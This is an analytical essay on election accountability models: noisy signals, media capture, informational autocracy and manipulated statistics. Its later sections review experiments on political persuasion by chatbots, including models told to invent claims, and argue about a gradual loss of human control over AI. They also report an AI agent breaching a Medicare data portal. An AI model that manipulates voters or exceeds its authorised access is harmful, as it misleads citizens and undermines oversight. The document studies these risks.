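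Voters don't need that much certainty to choose between two otherwise equal candidates, since even slight evidence can decide the choice. But one term provides very little evidence. Suppose a voter has four surveys and must guess whether the stock is steady or falling at a known rate, and she initially thinks both are equally likely. She would be right 59 percent of the time if the yearly decline is 0.2σ and 52 percent of the time if it is 0.05σ. In the model of Kartik and colleagues, voters with signals about this accurate eventually find a good politician, given unlimited time.

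### When the harm becomes permanent

Voters have limited time to act if the fish stock can collapse. Once too few fish are left to breed, removing the government won't bring the stock back. To prevent a collapse, voters need convincing evidence, then an election, then enough time for the new government's policy to work, all before that point.

Suppose the survey error is 5,000 tonnes, the stock loses 1,000 tonnes a year, and collapse becomes unavoidable after a loss of 12,000 tonnes. The evidence becomes convincing in year 11, but the next election is in year 12, when the stock reaches the point of no return, so voters are too late through no fault of their own. If the stock loses only 250 tonnes a year, the evidence takes 27 years to become convincing, but the point of no return is 48 years away, which leaves voters about two decades to act.

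If shocks do not accumulate, a slower decline is safer. When the decline is a quarter as fast, convincing evidence takes about two and a half times as long to arrive, but collapse takes four times as long. If shocks do accumulate, a slower decline is more dangerous. Suppose they are 5,000 tonnes a year and the point of no return is 100,000 tonnes away. A decline of 1,000 tonnes a year would reach that point in 100 years, just as the trend becomes convincing. A decline of 250 tonnes a year would reach it in 400 years, but the trend would take 1,600 years to become convincing. Judging whether elections can stop a decline therefore requires knowing whether it is obscured by shocks that accumulate.

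Voters can act sooner if they accept weaker evidence. If they required a trend of only one standard error, the waits of 11 and 27 years would shorten to 7 and 17, but voters would raise a false alarm about a steady stock about one time in six. That risk may be worth taking when the harm is permanent, just as evacuating the valley was right in the dam example even though the dam would probably have held.

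If a government restricts fishing in time and the stock survives, nobody may ever learn whether it was in danger. Fishman and Klunover's *To act or not to Act?* (2025) models an incumbent who can pay for a preventive policy when voters may never find out whether it was needed. A competent incumbent knows more than voters do about the danger, but she uses that knowledge only if voters judge her by the outcome alone, not by what it suggests about her future performance. This is awkward for the theory of selection, in which voters look at past results to predict how a politician will perform.

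## Signals shaped by those being judged

Luck, hidden work and delay can obscure results without anyone meaning them to. Incumbents also have a motive to obscure results on purpose, for example by leaning on newspapers or having officials shade a statistic. Adding this manipulation, m, to the earlier formula for the result that voters see gives

y = a + m + θ + ε

Noise is as likely to make an incumbent look worse as better. Manipulation is a *slant* because it nearly always makes her look better. Voters can fully correct for a slant if they can work out how large it is. Any part they can't predict acts like extra noise.

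### A slant that voters can work out

Suppose ability and noise each have a standard deviation of 1, re-election is worth 2 to the incumbent, and effort a and manipulation m burden her by a²/2 and m²/2. A unit of manipulation raises the result as much as a unit of effort, so the career-concerns formula gives the same amount of each, 2 × 0.399/√2, or 0.56. Voters expect this and subtract both amounts from the result. They therefore judge her ability as accurately as they would without manipulation, and she works just as hard.

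The incumbent gains nothing from manipulating the result, but she would do worse if she stopped, because voters would still subtract 0.56 from the result she reported. Her chance of winning an even race would fall from 50 percent to about 35.

Society loses whatever the manipulation uses up. If the incumbent had a fixed amount of working time and the same burdens, she would spend half that time on looking good. If she used public money, voters would pay for propaganda that they then had to discount.

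### A slant of unknown size

Incumbents probably differ in how easily they can manipulate results, and voters may not know which kind they have. They can subtract the average slant but not an individual incumbent's departure from it. If these departures have a spread of σm and are unrelated to ability, the share of discipline and selection that survives is

σθ/√(σθ² + σε² + σm²).

When ability and noise both have a spread of 1, this is 71 percent if voters know the slant. It falls to 58 percent when σm is 1, to 30 percent when σm is 3, and to 10 percent when σm is 10.

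Voters also select good manipulators. When σm is 3, re-elected incumbents average 0.24 more ability than the typical politician and 2.2 more manipulation in their results. An honest incumbent does badly because voters discount her results for manipulation she didn't do.

Manipulation can hide differences in ability even when voters know how it works. If weaker incumbents inflate their results more, enough to hide half of every difference in ability, the gain from selection drops from 71 to 45 percent of its noise-free value. But the incentive to work rises by about a quarter, because results bunch together near the cutoff and a little extra effort changes the outcome of more elections.

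In a large electorate, voters' separate mistakes average out, but a mistake they all share does not. In the table, ability has a spread of 1, and each voter misjudges the result by a separate amount with a spread of 3. In the last column, all voters also get their news from one broadcaster, whose slant is unknown and has a spread of 3. The average impression decides the election.

| Number of voters | Control that survives, separate mistakes only | Control that survives, with a shared slant as well |
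|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 23% |
| 100 | 96% | 31% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 32% |

Waiting doesn't remove the slant either if it lasts as long as the incumbent does. In the earlier example of nine noisy terms, a lasting slant with a spread of 1 cuts the accuracy of voters' judgment from 71 percent to 58 percent, and even an endless record would not raise it above 71 percent.

Several broadcasters with unrelated slants would partly cancel one another out. An incumbent therefore gains most if she can influence all of them.

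### What it costs to silence the press

In *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?*, Besley and Prat (2006) add news outlets to a model of elections to study when a government can afford to shape the signals voters use to judge it.

1. An incumbent is either good or bad, and voters don't learn which from their own lives before the vote.
2. If she is bad, all the outlets find proof of it with probability q. They can't invent proof.
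3. She privately offers each outlet something in return for silence. This may be a bribe, or a policy that helps the owner's other businesses. Because such favors are awkward and risky, it costs her c dollars to put one dollar in an outlet's pocket.
4. The outlets that publish the story share an audience worth v. The others earn nothing from it.
5. Voters read the news and keep her or replace her. If even one outlet publishes, they all find out.

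Suppose there are four outlets and the audience is worth $1 million. If all four published, each would earn $250,000, so that might seem enough to buy one off. But an outlet that refused while the other three stayed silent would have the story to itself and earn the full million. The government must therefore pay every outlet as if it alone had the story. With n outlets, silence is worth buying if

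n × c × v ≤ B,

where B is again the value of re-election. If B is $10 million and c is 2, the government can silence up to five outlets. With a sixth, the total rises to $12 million and it buys none of them, because silencing only some would achieve nothing.

Suppose half of all incumbents are bad and q is 0.6. With a free press, voters replace 30 percent of incumbents, and the chance of having a good politician in the next term rises from 50 to 65 percent. With a captured press, silence carries no information about the incumbent, so voters who hear nothing always keep her and the chance stays at 50 percent.

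The cost of a favor, c, depends on who owns the press. Besley and Prat expect it to be lowest for state-owned outlets without real independence, and highest for private outlets with many shareholders and no other business. A government can favor an owner who has other businesses through those businesses. Until 2003, for example, the group that included the carmaker FIAT controlled two of Italy's three leading newspapers, and it could benefit from road building and limits on Asian imports.

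Barriers to entry also help the government buy the media's silence. With the numbers above, ten outlets would open if each cost $60,000 to run, which is too many for the government to buy. If a license raised the cost to $150,000, the audience would support only four. A fifth would open because it could expect payment for silence, and the government could buy all five.

In another version of the model, outlets differ in how much they spend on reporting. The government pays only when few enough outlets have the story, so it buys off just the best newsrooms. If it will pay at most five outlets, a bad incumbent loses office only if the sixth-best newsroom also finds the proof.

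Vladimiro Montesinos, the intelligence chief in Peru under Alberto Fujimori, kept detailed records of his bribes. Besley and Prat cite research showing that he paid the media about a hundred times as much as judges and politicians, which suggests he considered the press the strongest check on the government.

They also compared 88 countries. Where the state had a large share of the newspaper market, corruption was higher and the head of government had been in office for an average of 12.4 years, compared with 5.2 years elsewhere. They call this evidence crude, and causation may run the other way, since leaders who stay in office longer have more time to take over newspapers.

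The model's assumption that one outlet can inform everybody is probably optimistic. If voters follow separate sources, as partisans do in Li and Hu's model, a government could save money by silencing only the sources that undecided voters use.

### Rulers who survive by seeming competent

In *Informational Autocrats*, Guriev and Treisman (2018) apply similar reasoning to countries without free elections. They argue that many recent autocrats stay in power by convincing people that they govern well, whereas Hitler, Stalin and Mao relied on terror and ideology.

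In one model, a ruler is either competent or incompetent. A small elite knows which he is, but the public doesn't. Competent rulers produce higher living standards on average, and the public overthrows a ruler it concludes is incompetent. He can censor the elite, buy its silence or blame a bad economy on events abroad. All of this takes money that he could have spent on living standards, so it lowers them further.

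Whether the strategy works depends on the size of the informed elite and on how closely the public follows political messages. In highly developed countries, the elite is usually too large to silence. In very poor countries, repression takes fewer resources. Countries between these extremes may become democracies or informational autocracies.

Guriev and Treisman show in an earlier version, *How Modern Dictators Survive*, that an incompetent ruler survives as long as economic shocks are not too large, and that his reputation may even improve over time although living standards fall. Surviving can itself improve his reputation. Suppose the public gives a new ruler an even chance of being competent. An incompetent ruler has a 20 percent chance each year of a disaster that he can't explain away, and a competent one has no such disasters. After three years without one, the public should put the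 ruler's chance of being competent at 66 percent.

Guriev and Treisman support the argument with data on rulers of non-democracies who lasted at least five years. Fifty-eight percent of those who took power in the 1980s presided over more than ten political killings a year, compared with 28 percent of those who took power in the 2000s. Surveys also show the gap in knowledge that the model requires. In democracies, highly educated people are more likely than others to approve of their government, but in authoritarian states they tend to be more critical. Guriev and Treisman acknowledge that economic growth, human rights campaigns and the end of the Cold War may also explain the fall in violence.

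The line between these regimes and weak democracies is fuzzy. Guriev and Treisman name Silvio Berlusconi in Italy and Cristina Kirchner in Argentina as leaders who combined features of both.

### When better information helps the regime

People who want to remove a ruler by revolt also have to judge whether enough others will join them. *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (Edmond 2013) models a regime that falls only if enough citizens revolt. Citizens have imperfect information about the regime's strength, and propaganda can make it look stronger than it is.

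Accurate information may not help citizens, as a simplified example shows. Suppose a regime falls if 40 percent of citizens rise up, and a citizen joins if she thinks the required share is below 50 percent. Without propaganda, citizens' estimates average the true 40 percent. Propaganda raises every estimate by 20 points, to an average of 60 percent, and citizens also make separate errors.

| Typical size of a citizen's own mistake | Share who join without propaganda | Share who join with propaganda | Does propaganda save the regime? |
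|---|---|---|---|
| 50 points | 58% | 42% | No |
| 20 points | 69% | 31% | Yes |
| 5 points | 98% | 2% | Yes |

The regime in the example survives when citizens see clearly, because they all see the same slanted picture, but falls when they see badly, because enough of them underestimate it by mistake. The example keeps the citizens' rule fixed, whereas citizens in Edmond's model know the regime's incentives and allow for them. *Information Revolutions and the Overthrow of Autocratic Regimes* (Edmond 2007), a draft of the theory, finds that even these citizens may misjudge the amount of manipulation, and that the regime becomes more likely to survive once the quality of information is high enough.

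More information and more reliable information can therefore have opposite effects. In the working paper version of the 2013 article, Edmond (2011) calculates that a percentage rise in reliability affects the regime's chances exactly twice as much as the same rise in quantity. If a new technology increases both by about the same percentage, the regime is more likely to fall. A technology that brings people much more news from sources the regime can slant would help the regime.

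### Bent figures

The national measures that Ferejohn's divided voters need, such as economic growth, often come from the government. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez 2022) compares official growth with satellite records of light at night, which rises with economic activity and is hard to fake. It finds that the same increase in light goes with more reported growth in autocracies than in democracies, and estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 percent. The data cover 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, according to a Becker Friedman Institute summary.

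If a government inflates growth by 35 percent, true growth of 2 percent becomes a reported 2.7 percent. After ten years, the economy seems to have grown by 31 percent when it has grown by 22 percent. Citizens who knew the exact inflation could divide the reported rate by 1.35 to get the true one. But if they knew only that their government inflated growth by somewhere between 0 and 70 percent, then when it reported 2.7 percent, true growth could be anywhere from 1.6 to 2.7 percent.

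Night-time light may also track growth differently in autocracies for reasons other than manipulation, such as a different mix of industries. Martinez finds that the gap remains after he accounts for many such differences, and that it is larger where governments have more reason to exaggerate or face weaker checks. In an interview with the Harris School of Public Policy, he adds that autocracies avoid inflating figures that outsiders can check, such as trade, and concentrate on public investment and government consumption. Citizens would need to know how far their own government exaggerates, and an average across autocracies gives them little information about that.

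Democratic governments can also make their finances look better than they are. They may delay a payment until the next budget year, or borrow through a public company that the official deficit leaves out. Some also misreport. In spring 2009, Greece's government reported a deficit of 3.7 percent of GDP for that year. In October, weeks after an election, the new government announced that it would be about 12.5 percent, a figure voters had not known when they voted.

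An incumbent can undermine trust in a statistic without changing it. On August 1, 2025, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported weak job growth for July and cut its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000 jobs. Hours later, President Donald Trump fired the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, and said without evidence that she had rigged the figures. Revisions are routine because survey replies keep arriving after the first estimate. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed to the same post in his first term, called the firing groundless.

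The White House then nominated E. J. Antoni, an economist at the conservative Heritage Foundation and a critic of the agency, but withdrew his name at the end of September. A government shutdown that fall stopped the agency's household survey for October, so there was no official unemployment rate for that month.

None of this shows that anyone altered a figure, but if a commissioner can lose her job over bad news, voters have reason to wonder whether her successors will soften it, and by how much. Their doubt has the same effect as a slant of unknown size, even if no later figure is altered. True good news also helps the incumbent less, because fewer people believe it.

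### Persuasion by chatbots

Governments and parties can also try to change how voters interpret the facts. Until recently, they did this mostly by sending many people the same message. AI chatbots can argue with each person separately, and researchers have tested how well this works.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test. In it, 76,977 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, the systems behind chatbots. A model told simply to be persuasive moved people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no such conversation. Telling the model to use facts and evidence raised this to 10.6 points. Giving it personal details about the person added less than one point.

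People's opinions of candidates seem harder to change than their opinions of policies. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment by Hause Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans chatted with a model that supported Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the model's candidate rose by two or three points out of 100. In a similar test on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs, opinion moved by more than ten points.

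Recent models are also more persuasive than campaign material and skilled people. For *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), Chen, Kalla and Le ran two experiments with 19,145 people. In the first, chatbots raised support by 20 percentage points for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition, compared with 14 points for a campaign video. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), which tested an older model in December 2024, found no significant difference between AI and a human video, according to Chen and colleagues.

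Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with laypeople, professional canvassers and elite debaters, four of them world champions, in 18,978 conversations. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win cash prizes, but AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than they did. When the researchers limited AI to human typing speed and message length, it lost its lead over debaters who had trained against it. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12, so AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver.

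In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), chatbots raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, with 14,779 people in all. The versions that changed attitudes most did not win the most signatures, so changing someone's opinion and getting them to act appear to be different skills. Most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported the cause, so a party might gain more by using chatbots to get its supporters to vote than to convert opponents.

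### How long it lasts and how true it is

The effects fade gradually. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect remained after a month, and about a third remained in the experiment on Harris and Trump. When participants in the debater study were contacted again after five to ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Anyone trying to sway an election would therefore want the conversations to happen shortly before the vote, and voters already tend to give recent events too much weight.

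In the 2025 study, 81 percent of the models' claims were rated accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that 30 percent of the claims made by a model set up to be as persuasive as possible would be inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average. But the persuasion did not seem to come from falsehoods. Telling a model to make up information led it to make more false claims but did not make it more persuasive.

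In the debating study, the share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people thought that partner had lied (Hackenburg and colleagues report a correlation of 0.05). If voters can't tell how much a source is distorting the facts, they can't correct for the distortion.

Voters may do better at allowing for bias if someone tells them it is there. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that, in conversations about economic misconceptions, a chatbot persuades people less when they believe it is politically biased. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) finds that a short warning beforehand gives some protection. Labels that only identify a message as AI-generated have not reduced its effect, according to work that Hackenburg and colleagues cite. That fits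 the theory, because knowing that a machine wrote a message doesn't reveal which way it leans. Even after a warning about bias, voters must guess how large it is, and if they guess too high, they will also dismiss true claims.

### Why mass persuasion is still hard

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, argue that people have overestimated AI's effect on elections. They point out that the AI-driven disruption many had predicted for the 2024 elections didn't happen. They also cite a review of 40 field experiments, which estimated that campaign contact and advertising have an average effect of zero on Americans' choices in general elections. In another study, about 1.7 million persuadable voters each received an average of 754 political advertisements over eight months, with minimal effect. People mostly vote out of long-standing loyalties, pay little attention to politics and change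 their minds only slightly when they meet new arguments.

Simon and Altay wrote in July 2025, before most of the results above came out. The newer experiments show that a chatbot can be more persuasive than an advertisement when someone talks to it for several minutes. But the researchers paid their participants, so the experiments don't show that many voters would have such a conversation. If a conversation moves support by three points and one voter in twenty has it, average support moves by 0.15 points. However, according to the debating study, hundreds of millions of people already use chatbots every week, sometimes to talk about politics, so the persuader may not have to seek them out.

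These experiments measured views on policies and candidates, beliefs about economics, signatures and donations, but not whether a conversation changed people's judgment of how well a government had performed. The closest is *Enhancing Citizen-Government Communication with AI* (2025), in which people rated AI-reworked official replies to citizens' messages, including how much each reply added to their trust in government, but such replies are a small part of a government's record.

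The results for candidates may be the better guide, because voters already have experience of the incumbent and often a party loyalty. Both should make them harder to persuade than on an unfamiliar policy. But a voter can't check national inflation or the state of flood defenses from her own life, and a chatbot could supply many claims about either.

For a rough calculation, suppose again that the incumbent's vote varies by 8 points for other reasons, and that every voter talks to a chatbot whose slant has an unpredictable effect. If that effect is typically 3 points, the incumbent's incentive to work falls by about 6 percent. If it is typically 10 points, the incentive falls by 38 percent. These figures are closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because they treat points of support as votes and far fewer people would have the conversation.

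Rival campaigns with equally good chatbots might largely cancel each other out. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the campaigns could not offset the influence of a company that supplies both sides and can decide which positions its models will argue for.

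## Gradual loss of human control over AI as a test case

Chatbots that sway voters are one part of a larger change that worries some AI researchers. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could gradually lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over work and decisions that used to need humans. This could happen without any AI rebelling. Companies, officials and consumers each hand a little more to machines because they are better or cheaper, and those who refuse fall behind.

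The AI researcher Paul Christiano described a similar danger in his 2019 essay *What Failure Looks Like*. He thought machine learning would help society "get what we can measure", and that this could cause a slow catastrophe. The same problem occurs on a smaller scale when an incumbent neglects bridges to keep the trains on time.

The voting models describe politicians who shirk, steal or pander in countries where people do the work and elections decide who governs, so applying them to a gradual loss of human control over AI is an inference. The scenario is still a hard test of what the models require, because voters would have to notice and punish a change that is slow and partly hidden.

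### Two kinds of control

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways people keep large institutions working in their interest. Explicit control means deliberate acts such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. Implicit control exists because institutions need people. A government needs workers to tax, officials to run its offices and soldiers who will follow orders, so it has reason to keep them educated and reasonably content even when no election is near. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that implicit control matters more, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

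AI could weaken both. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay as rich as before or become richer, but their share of influence shrinks. Elections continue, while politicians rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass and how to write them. The economy may look healthy by every usual measure. In the United States, workers have received about 60 percent of GDP for over a century. If AI doubled the size of the economy while that share fell to 40 percent, total pay would still rise by a third.

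In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Relative disempowerment could lead to absolute disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified model in which wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before AI has taken over all of them.

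They also doubt that one institution could make up for another's failure. If the state taxed AI companies to give everyone an income, people would depend on the state for their living, but the state would no longer depend on their taxes.

### The seven requirements applied

The threat of removal can protect human influence only if the seven requirements hold for it. They fare very differently.

1. The incumbent's conduct must change outcomes. A government can limit what officials and companies delegate to AI, but its limits achieve less if other countries have none. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the strongest economies might end up in the states whose people have lost the most influence. If only a fifth of what happens to people's influence depended on their own government, it would have a fifth of the incentive to protect it. This requirement holds in part today and would weaken as the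 change went on.
2. Voters must see the outcomes that matter to them. They see wages, prices and waiting times, but no standard statistic shows how many important decisions people still make. Incumbents put their effort where voters can see it, so this is among the worst failures.
3. Voters must see these outcomes before the vote. Voters may feel the benefits of AI within one term and the loss of influence only decades later, so this requirement fails about as badly.
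4. The signal must stand out from chance. The share of income that goes to workers also moves with recessions and commodity prices, and a slow trend can take decades to show. Fast AI progress would make the trend easier to see, but would leave less time to respond. How badly the requirement fails depends on the speed of the change.
5. The people whom voters are judging must not shape the signal. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to spend their growing wealth on influencing policy and public opinion, while people get more of their news and advice through AI. Many voters would then share the same slant. This requirement was never fully met, and AI makes the failure worse.
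6. Voters must use a common standard. They have a rough one for the economy but none for how much influence people should keep. A government could satisfy separate groups one at a time, with payments for displaced workers or cheaper electricity near data centers, much as Ferejohn's incumbent plays off a divided electorate. Voters can still agree on a specific complaint, so the failure is partial.
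7. Removal must hurt the incumbent and bring in someone who would act differently. Losing office still hurts, but a successor would face the same pressure from rival companies and countries. If every party would hand over decisions at the same rate, voters gain nothing by choosing between them. Even the endless search in the model of Kartik and colleagues succeeds only if some politicians are good.

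### When restraint loses votes

Poor information usually shrinks the re-election gap toward zero, so a conscientious incumbent at least loses nothing by behaving well. But the gap can turn negative, so that good conduct lowers her chance of re-election. This would happen if handing decisions to AI raised living standards first and lowered them later.

Suppose a government decides at the start of a four-year term whether to limit the handover. Without limits, living standards gain 1 unit with a time constant of 2 years but also lose 3 units with a time constant of 20 years. Ability and luck each have a spread of 1 unit, and every race would otherwise be even. The table shows the outcomes without limits relative to those with limits.

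| Years after the decision | Gain so far | Loss so far | Net effect on living standards | Change in the chance of re-election for whoever is in office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.54 | +0.32 | +9 points |
| 8 | 0.98 | 0.99 | −0.01 | 0 |
| 12 | 1.00 | 1.35 | −0.36 | −10 points |
| 20 | 1.00 | 1.90 | −0.90 | −24 points |

The handover eventually lowers living standards by 2 units, but it raises the incumbent's chance of winning the first election from 50 to 59 percent. The re-election gap for restraint is therefore −0.09. Voters start to punish the handover only in year 12, when the politician who chose it may have retired.

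With a negative gap, B × (re-election gap) ≥ b can't hold if the incumbent gains anything by giving up restraint. If re-election is worth 10 to her, she loses 0.9 by choosing restraint, so she will do so only if the long-term result is worth at least that much to her. A larger reward for re-election can make up for a weak signal when the gap is positive, but here it strengthens the temptation to give up restraint.

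Elections would also select the wrong politicians. Suppose half of all politicians would impose limits, a politician's ability and luck in each term are independent of those in the last, and voters keep anyone whose results are above average. Those who impose limits win reelection 45 percent of the time, and the others 55 percent. Over many elections, the share of officeholders who impose limits falls from 50 percent to about 45 percent. If the gain by the first election were a full unit, the share would fall to 36 percent.

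Voters in this example keep governments under which they have done well, as Key thought voters did. They could correct for the handover if they knew how much it had improved the results. If they knew only that some governments were raising growth this way, they would not know how large a bias to correct for.

Whether the gap turns negative depends on which effects voters feel first. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), which argues for taxing AI use, compares AI with early industrial Britain, where real wages stagnated for about 40 years while output per worker grew rapidly. If AI costs people their jobs before it makes them richer, governments that let it spread will lose votes early, and those that restrain it will benefit. Early job losses seem at least as plausible as an early boom. But a government could respond by compensating the people who lose out while letting the handover of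 control to AI continue. Voters would then no longer feel the harm that would have warned them about the handover.

### A state that needs its citizens less

Better information could in principle fix most of these failures. It would not help if the state stopped depending on its citizens, because incumbents would then want different things, even if voters could see everything.

Let D be what an incumbent loses, apart from votes, when she neglects citizens. Neglect may reduce tax revenue, cause strikes or demoralize the army. She then behaves well if

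B × (re-election gap) + D ≥ b.

In the earlier example, B was 10, b was 2 and luck had narrowed the gap to 0.16, too little for good conduct. If neglect also harms the incumbent in other ways, so that D is 1, the left side rises to 2.6 and she behaves well. If AI then takes over the work that the state taxes and the guarding of its buildings, D falls toward zero and she misbehaves again, although voters know exactly as much as before. This is one way to express implicit control in the terms of the voting models. It also explains why an autocrat who faces no election may still build schools, since D alone can exceed b.

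Kulveit and colleagues point to *rentier states*, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue. These states need less from their citizens and can use the money to keep the loyalty of the elite and the army. The comparison is suggestive, but oil doesn't determine a country's politics. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so established institutions may survive a fall in D.

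Elections also depend on people, because officials count the votes and the police and army obey the winner. Suppose an incumbent who loses gives up power with probability c. The re-election gap then shrinks to c times its former size. With the original gap of 0.32 and a required gap of 0.2, she behaves well only if c is at least 62.5 percent. The value of c depends partly on the ability of police and soldiers to refuse orders, and Kulveit and colleagues worry that automating security forces would remove that discretion.

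Irwin, Wu and Barez want governments to tax AI use before they lose the incentive to look after citizens. Their *token tax* is a surcharge on the text that AI models process, collected at the point of sale. It would protect public revenue, but a government that relied on it might resemble a rentier state. They propose taxing only final use, which partly avoids this because the revenue depends on customers having money to spend. If that money came mostly from the government, though, the government would largely be taxing its own payments.

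### Objections to the scenario

Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), a post on the economist Tyler Cowen's blog, calls the argument one of the smarter ones on AI risk but far from convincing. It questions whether humans were ever in control, and predicts that ownership of AI will be decentralized and that checks and balances will last. It points out that an individual has almost no bargaining power against a society united against him, but that societies hardly ever unite in this way. It also sees no reason why AIs in China and America would collude against humans.

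Kulveit and colleagues answer much of this in their paper. Their scenario needs no coordinated grab for power, so a lack of collusion doesn't rule it out. They also argue that checks and balances don't favor human interests as such. Tobacco companies, for example, used their wealth for decades to influence government policy and public attitudes. The point about the lone individual is stronger, but others may leave him alone partly because they need people like him as workers, customers and neighbors. The scenario removes this implicit control.

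In the more detailed critique, *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that the scenario includes only feedback that makes matters worse. In his view, people who lose jobs or autonomy would interpret what was happening, organize and fight back. He expects blocs to form for and against AI, and thinks displaced professionals may organize better than earlier workers did. He also expects countries to diverge because the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions, and this would make a uniform global loss of control less likely.

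Jedlička's historical examples are better evidence that people try to resist than that they succeed. The Luddites broke power looms in 1811 and 1812 and the Swing rioters broke threshing machines in the 1830s, but he grants that their direct impact was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people wouldn't simply coordinate because pressures in one area spread to others. For example, companies that gain from replacing workers can spend the proceeds on changing the laws and attitudes that would have stopped them. Differences between countries help only if the more cautious ones can keep up with the rest.

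His best point is that people who act on what they expect don't need to wait for bad results. He uses the term *social singularity* for an upheaval that people cause before very advanced AI arrives, because they expect it.

### What voters did in 2026

The American midterm elections of November 2026 offer some evidence, because Democrats won both houses of Congress after a campaign in which AI was an issue. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), lists AI among many factors but says it "stood out as a newly prominent issue". Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judges that AI decided people's votes only in certain local races and ballot measures. The two accounts differ mainly in emphasis.

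*AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) quotes a Republican pollster who found that AI ranked last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1 percent. An NBC exit poll cited in *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) found that 56 percent called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor. Both findings can be true if the first poll asked for the main reason and the second let people name several. A concern that is major for most voters but decisive for few creates only a small re-election gap.

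Voters were much clearer when the question was specific. According to Mills, the side that opposed data centers won 40 of 41 local ballot measures. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that big majorities opposed building them in their own community. Hashim adds that Goldman Sachs warned investors of temporary bans that might affect about 45 percent of the planned growth in American data center capacity. This is the kind of restraining feedback that Jedlička found missing. A ballot measure also avoids the re-election gap, because voters decide the question themselves and don't need to give an incumbent a reason to act.

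But a data center is a large building that neighbors can see, and it may raise their electricity bills. The other AI issues that WilmerHale names, job losses and children's use of chatbots, are also close to daily life. None of these issues is a measure of human influence over the economy or the state. In a discussion reported by Mills, an adviser to Democratic campaigns said that voters weren't angry about any one thing AI was doing, but felt that the world was less and less in their control. Voters may therefore sense something like disempowerment directly, but an incumbent can learn little from that feeling about what she must do to be re-elected.

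Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, expect voters to judge in 2028 whether politicians did anything about AI, and say new policies will have to affect how voters feel in their daily lives. If so, politicians will have more reason to lower bills and protect jobs than to limit delegation to AI, because nobody would notice the benefits of those limits by 2028.

### Voting on forecasts, and AI as a monitor

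Voters can avoid some of this by voting prospectively, on what they expect AI to do. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026), a Democratic congresswoman, argues that voters backed limits on AI in the midterms and that her party can't wait until 2028 to deliver them. Prospective voting can be effective even if few people change their votes. Suppose the incumbent's vote varies by 8 points for other reasons. If fear of future harm takes 2 points from a government that hasn't limited AI, its chance of winning an otherwise even race falls by about 10 percentage points, which would cancel the 9 points it gains from early prosperity in the example.

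Voters can't check forecasts before the election, so a politician who follows public opinion on AI may win whether or not the public is right, as in models of pandering. If the public favors restraint, politicians who pander will restrain AI even in useless or misdirected ways. Support for restraint could also fade if several prosperous years passed without the harm people expected.

AI could help voters judge both forecasts and governments. Someone who would never read a budget or a thousand-page bill could ask an AI what had changed and who gained. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest better forecasting tools and AI delegates that represent people's interests. In *The Division of Understanding* (2026), a formal model of work and elections, modern economies push workers toward the knowledge that makes production efficient, which may not be the knowledge that helps them judge policy.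 AI could improve or worsen this, depending on whether it takes over the narrow tasks of specialists or the work of coordinators, who put the pieces together. In the second case, fewer people may learn how the whole fits together. A better-informed group can help other citizens by publishing its analysis, but nothing in the model guarantees that it will.

An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute makes a similar judgment about AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. It argues that agents may help repair weak democracies as well as weaken them, but that nobody can assume they will support democratic values by default. Voters also have a poor check on both the government and the AI model if they monitor the government with the same model it relies on.

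### Incidents as signals

A gradual loss of control may still produce sudden events. When an AI system does something alarming, voters can learn how well their government prepared, as they do from a hurricane in an example by Ashworth and colleagues. A single event can also give voters a shared topic, unlike a gradual trend.

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a portal for data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of the breach until September, so Australians voting in July or August could not have taken it into account. Such a delay would rarely matter by itself, because Australian parliaments last up to three years and a three-month delay hides only about one incident in twelve from voters at the next election. Incidents that are never reported do more damage to accountability than those reported late.

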